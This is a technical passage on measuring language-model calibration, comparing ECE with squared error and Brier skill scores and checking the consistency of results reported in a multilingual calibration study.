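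The calibration gaps that ECE measures can explain almost none of the rise in squared error from 0.047 to 0.060. Squared error is the average squared gap between the bins' mean confidences and mean scores, plus the variance of S − C inside the bins. With ten equal-mass bins and an ECE of 0.007, the absolute gaps add up to 0.07. Even if one bin had the whole 0.07, it would add only 0.07² / 10, or about 0.0005, to squared error. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from inside the bins. Either the recalibrated scores separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones less well, or they contained errors that cancelled within bins.

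One possible cause is overfitting. A curve fitted to one group uses fewer ratings than a single curve fitted to all groups, so it fits more of the noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having enough calibration data.

The 0.003 improvement in ECE is also so small that it could easily be chance. If the ratings varied equally in all ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a squared error of 0.060 would need nearly 8,000 summaries to bring the ECE caused by noise alone down to 0.007. The difference in squared error between the two methods is 0.013, more than a quarter of the binning method's total.

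The best method also depended on the metric in the study's tests with binary correctness. On MMLU, it compared recalibration methods for two LLMs and two prompt styles. Platt scaling had the lowest ECE in all four combinations, but group isotonic regression had the lowest Brier score in all four. Platt scaling also made confidence less useful for selecting correct answers.

### When most answers are wrong

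Squared error is also deceptively small when nearly all scores are 0. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Beyond the Final Layer*, which tested LLMs on four-option questions in 15 languages, with 1,000 questions per language. The table below shows some results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The last column is the skill score, calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score.

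| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.26 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.12 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 0.082 | 0.194 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 0.419 | 0.196 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 0.284 | 0.273 | −0.11 |

Chinese has the highest ECE of all 15 languages but the second-lowest Brier score of the 14 non-English languages. Zhou and colleagues explain that the model's Chinese accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, while its mean confidence was 23.2%. Low confidence in mostly wrong answers gets a good Brier score even if it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They advise against interpreting calibration measures for languages where accuracy is at or below chance.

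The skill score supports their account of the Brier score. Always predicting 0.231 would give a Brier score of 0.231 × 0.769 = 0.178, which is better than the model's 0.196. When the 14 languages are ranked by skill score instead of Brier score, Chinese drops from second-best to second-worst, ahead of only Japanese.

The reported ECE of 0.419 is harder to accept. ECE can't exceed the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, because averaging inside bins can only cancel errors. The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.222 for the correct Chinese answers and 0.236 for the incorrect ones, so the average absolute difference is 0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361, which is less than the reported ECE.

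Another result in the paper fails a similar check. If ECE weights each bin by its share of the answers, its square can't exceed the Brier score, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. For the Mistral model in Bengali, the paper reports an ECE of 0.497, whose square is 0.247, but a Brier score of 0.117. Giving every occupied bin the same weight could produce these figures, because a few answers in sparse bins would then count as much as hundreds in a crowded one.
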